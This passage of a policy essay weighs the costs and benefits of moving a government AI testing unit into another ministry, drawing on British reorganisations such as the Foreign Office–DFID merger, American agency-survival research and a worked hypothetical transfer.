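The unit would normally do 833 person-years of work in those ten months, so it would lose 4 per cent of its output. A ministry could tolerate that loss if it were spread evenly across the staff. The loss would be much worse if it fell on the few people who can test an unreleased model, because nobody else could do their work while they sorted out new passes, computers and contracts.

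Aligning salaries can cost far more than setting up a new ministry. When Tony Blair's government formed the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001, setting it up cost £9 million and lost productivity cost about £24 million, while aligning the salaries of staff from the two old departments cost £140 million. Moving an AI testing unit carries a similar risk on a smaller scale, because specialists already in the new ministry may demand the technical allowances that the unit's researchers receive. Managers could avoid this cost by withdrawing the allowances, but they would then probably lose the researchers.

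The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) estimated that 51 reorganisations between 2005 and 2009 cost £780 million, or about £15 million each. About 85 per cent of that went on public bodies outside the main departments, so the average matches the Institute for Government's figure only by coincidence.

Moving an existing unit into an existing ministry should cost less than creating a department, since the receiving ministry already has ministers, offices and a payroll. But Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, thought the friction of changing departments "very often does exceed the benefit", according to Hallsworth, White and Halpern (2009).

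### Ten months of AI progress

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete alone was doubling in under five months. At that rate, the tasks would become at least four times as long during a ten-month disruption, for example from two hours of a skilled person's work to eight. At the institute's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, they would become about 2.4 times as long.

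The practical danger of reorganising is that a test the unit postpones for ten months may no longer be hard enough when someone runs it. The government as a whole does not fall four times further behind, because most of its staff keep working normally and those who slow down still do 80 per cent of their work. Models would also improve just as fast if the government left its ministries alone. The fourfold figure covers only cyber tasks, the trend may change, and a model that can do a task four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous.

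### The foreign office merger

In September 2020 Boris Johnson merged the Foreign Office with the Department for International Development, which ran most of Britain's aid. The National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of the Foreign & Commonwealth Office* (2024) found that the merger had cost at least £24.7 million by March 2023. That figure excludes lost productivity and the full cost of two large computer systems.

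Officials had planned 12 programmes with 59 strands of work, and expected to finish in about two years. In 2022 they cut the plan to seven programmes, which they completed the following April. By then seven people had been transformation director, some for only a few months.

Experienced staff left faster after the merger. Yearly turnover among Grade 6 officials, who rank just below the senior civil service, rose from 5.3 per cent in 2019–20 to 10.4 per cent in 2022–23. In the senior civil service, it rose from 7.6 to 11.7 per cent. But the National Audit Office could not separate the merger's effects from those of the pandemic, a series of international crises and cuts to aid. The number of expert development advisers also fell by 14 per cent, from 867 in 2019 to 747 in 2022, although the department may have needed fewer of them with a smaller aid budget.

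Former aid officials had to get higher security clearance, and Dunton (2025) reports that nationality rules barred some of them from certain jobs. An AI institute that recruits abroad could face the same obstacle if it moved into a security ministry. Unhappy aid officials could also find work at charities quite easily, as AI testers can find work at AI developers.

The merger had benefits too. The auditors found that diplomats and aid staff responded better to an Ebola outbreak in Uganda because they worked together. But the department never measured the benefits systematically, so the auditors could not judge whether the merger was worth the money. Before moving responsibility for AI safety, a government could record how long test results take to reach a minister and how often other ministries act on them. It could then compare those figures with new ones two years later.

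### Which British departments lasted

British prime ministers have repeatedly created a department for science or technology, and their successors have usually broken it up. Most of the dates below come from Civil Service World.

| Department | Years | Where most of its work went |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Scientific and Industrial Research | 1916–1965 | New research councils and the Ministry of Technology |
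| Ministry of Technology | 1964–1970 | Department of Trade and Industry |
| Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills | 2007–2009 | Department for Business, Innovation and Skills |
| DSIT | 2023–2026 | The business and culture departments and the Cabinet Office |

The 2007 department lasted 23 months. The Institute for Government thinks Gordon Brown created it largely to bring an ally, John Denham, back into the cabinet without removing anyone else. It closed before officials had finished aligning staff pay.

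Three other bodies created in the same period, each joining overlapping work, still exist: the Department for Work and Pensions (2001), the tax authority HMRC (2005) and the Ministry of Justice (2007). HMRC combined two tax-collecting bodies, an idea William Gladstone had favoured in the nineteenth century. Before the Department for Work and Pensions was created, a committee of officials compared two ways of combining jobs and benefits work and ran local trials. The committee recommended expanding the education and employment department, but Blair expanded the benefits department instead. The planning still helped, because officials had already dealt with many of the practical problems.

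A department can have a good reason to exist and still be closed, though observers often decide which reasons were good after seeing which departments lasted. In 2010 the Institute for Government praised the logic of both the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department of Energy and Climate Change. Theresa May closed the climate department six years later. She wanted two new departments for Brexit and trade, and the law allows only 21 secretaries of state, so she had to close an existing one. DSIT also had a clear logic, according to critics of its abolition, but it lasted less than three and a half years.

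Technology departments may be especially likely to be merged or split because every ministry uses technology, so several others can reasonably claim the work. The Cabinet Office is much more secure as a department. It was one of the few that no prime minister merged or split between 1979 and 2009, but it repeatedly took on extra functions and later lost them. The Government Digital Service, for example, started there in 2011, moved to DSIT in 2024 and went to the culture department in 2026. AI safety could leave the Cabinet Office in the same way.

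A technical body can outlast the departments that oversee it. The National Physical Laboratory, founded in 1900, belonged to the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, then to the Ministry of Technology, and still maintains Britain's measurement standards. Its work is useful under any government, and few ministers would want to take it over.

### How American agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) examined how long American government agencies survive. It used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 per cent) no longer existed. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found far fewer closures, partly because it missed agencies that were created and closed between the two dates it compared.

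Lewis followed each agency year by year and estimated the risk that it would end in a given year if it had survived until then. On average, about 4 per cent ended each year. He then compared agencies in different circumstances:

- agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action;
- a president from a different party than the one in office at an agency's creation raised the risk by about 67 per cent;
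- the risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency;
- an agency's own line in the budget made no clear difference.

A modest difference in yearly risk adds up over time. If an agency created by executive action had a 4 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have about a 66 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, that chance would be about 82 per cent.

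The comparison probably overstates what a law achieves by itself, because Congress tends to pass laws for agencies that already have strong support. A British government with a secure majority can also change the law more easily than an American president can. Still, neither the British nor the American AI institute began with a law of its own, so both started in the higher-risk group.

Lewis counted an agency as a survivor if the government moved it whole to another department. He counted it as ended if it lost its name, place and purpose, even when its staff continued some of the work elsewhere. The British institute's move in 2026 would therefore count as survival. The study is good evidence about how organisations end, but weaker evidence about whether their work continued or was good.

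### Four ways to avoid a move

A government can often fix the problem behind a proposed move without transferring responsibility. It could start with a statutory duty to report and reply, like the one in Britain's climate law, which outlasted the ministry responsible for it. This would make it harder for ministers to hide bad results, but it would not guarantee the testers enough money or staff, or settle a dispute between two ministries.

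A direct reporting line would let the head of the testing unit write to the prime minister without a minister's permission. This addresses delays and the risk that officials soften findings before they reach the prime minister. Leung's two jobs gave Britain something similar while the institute was still in DSIT. The line is only useful if the prime minister reads the reports, and other ministries can still ignore them. A minister who feels bypassed may also stop defending the unit's budget.

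A ring-fenced budget stops a growth minister from spending the testers' money on something else, but the finance ministry can still cut the total at the next spending review. Lewis's result on budget lines suggests that separate funding may do little to help an agency survive, although he used the lines as a rough sign of an agency's size and did not study ring-fencing.

A joint minister works for two departments. The Institute for Government recommended considering joint ministers and joint offices before a reorganisation, and both suit an issue that is split between two departments. If the digital ministry tests models and the interior ministry handles attacks, a minister in both can see the whole problem. But the minister still has two budgets, two groups of officials and two superiors who may disagree. Moving responsibility can also create a joint minister, as Narayan's post in the Cabinet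 Office and the business department shows.

Funding and reporting lines can change within weeks, so changing them suits a fast-moving subject better than a reorganisation does. But none of the four measures gives the testers' ministry power over other ministries.

### When an expensive move is right

The strongest reason to move responsibility, despite the drawbacks, is that the old ministry cannot get others to act. According to Dunton, Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government usually prefers to leave departments alone but makes an exception for issues that affect all of government. He thinks Britain's Brexit department failed partly because officials elsewhere resented instructions from newcomers who knew less about their subjects. An AI unit that tells the health ministry to disconnect a hospital system could face the same resentment.

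Cost is a weak objection in such a case. The Institute for Government's two highest figures, £15 million and £34 million, total £49 million, about a tenth of the new money Britain set aside in October 2026 for AI testing, cyber defences and related protection. If other ministries ignore warnings about their computers, one serious attack could cost more than the move.

The argument for moving responsibility depends on the new ministry being able to command the others. Britain's digital service struggled to do this from the Cabinet Office, so moving responsibility to the centre does not guarantee that other ministries will obey. A cabinet committee under the prime minister might have the same authority at much lower cost, and the government has no need to move the testers if ministries would obey the committee. Ministries that would ignore the committee may ignore the new ministry too, unless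 its staff can check every week whether they have complied.

The time a move takes also counts against it. The Institute for Government found that a new department takes at least two years to settle and three or more to produce the expected benefits. Burnham therefore closed DSIT just as those benefits should have begun to appear. A mistaken move is also hard to reverse. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians hesitate to end agencies because they cannot undo the decision and a replacement costs money. Specialists who resign over a move may not return if the next prime minister reverses it.

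Moving responsibility is therefore likely to be worthwhile if the old ministry failed because it lacked authority, the new one has that authority, and no less disruptive change would give it to the old one. The specialists must also be willing to move, and the new arrangement must have a good chance of lasting well beyond three years.

### A hypothetical transfer

Suppose a digital ministry has 1,000 people working on AI, of whom 120 test models and 60 coordinate with other ministries. Over two years the testers have written 20 urgent warnings about weaknesses in hospitals, power networks and benefit systems. Other ministries acted on eight and did nothing about nine. The digital minister held back the other three to avoid embarrassing a developer. The prime minister wants to move all 1,000 people to the cabinet office.

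Only the nine ignored warnings show a lack of authority. Giving the testers a legal right to send their findings straight to the prime minister would deal with the three that were withheld. For the other nine, the prime minister could first chair a committee that sets deadlines. Suppose that after six months the ministries have acted on only three of the nine, because the committee has no staff to check their progress.

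The prime minister now has a good reason to move the 60 coordinators. Moving them would take about two person-years of work by the Institute for Government's formula, compared with 33 for the whole group. The testers would keep their laboratory, pay and managers. A few could work in the cabinet office for part of each week to answer technical questions from ministries that receive orders.

An election is due in two years, and the opposition has promised to restore a strong digital ministry. A new government might reverse a transfer of 1,000 people before it produced any benefit, but could send 60 people back without much damage.

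The answer would change if the digital minister had held back nine warnings and other ministries had ignored only three, because the testers' main problem would then be their own ministry. If the minister also found ways around the testers' legal right to report, it would be worth spending about four person-years to move all 120 testers so that their warnings get out.
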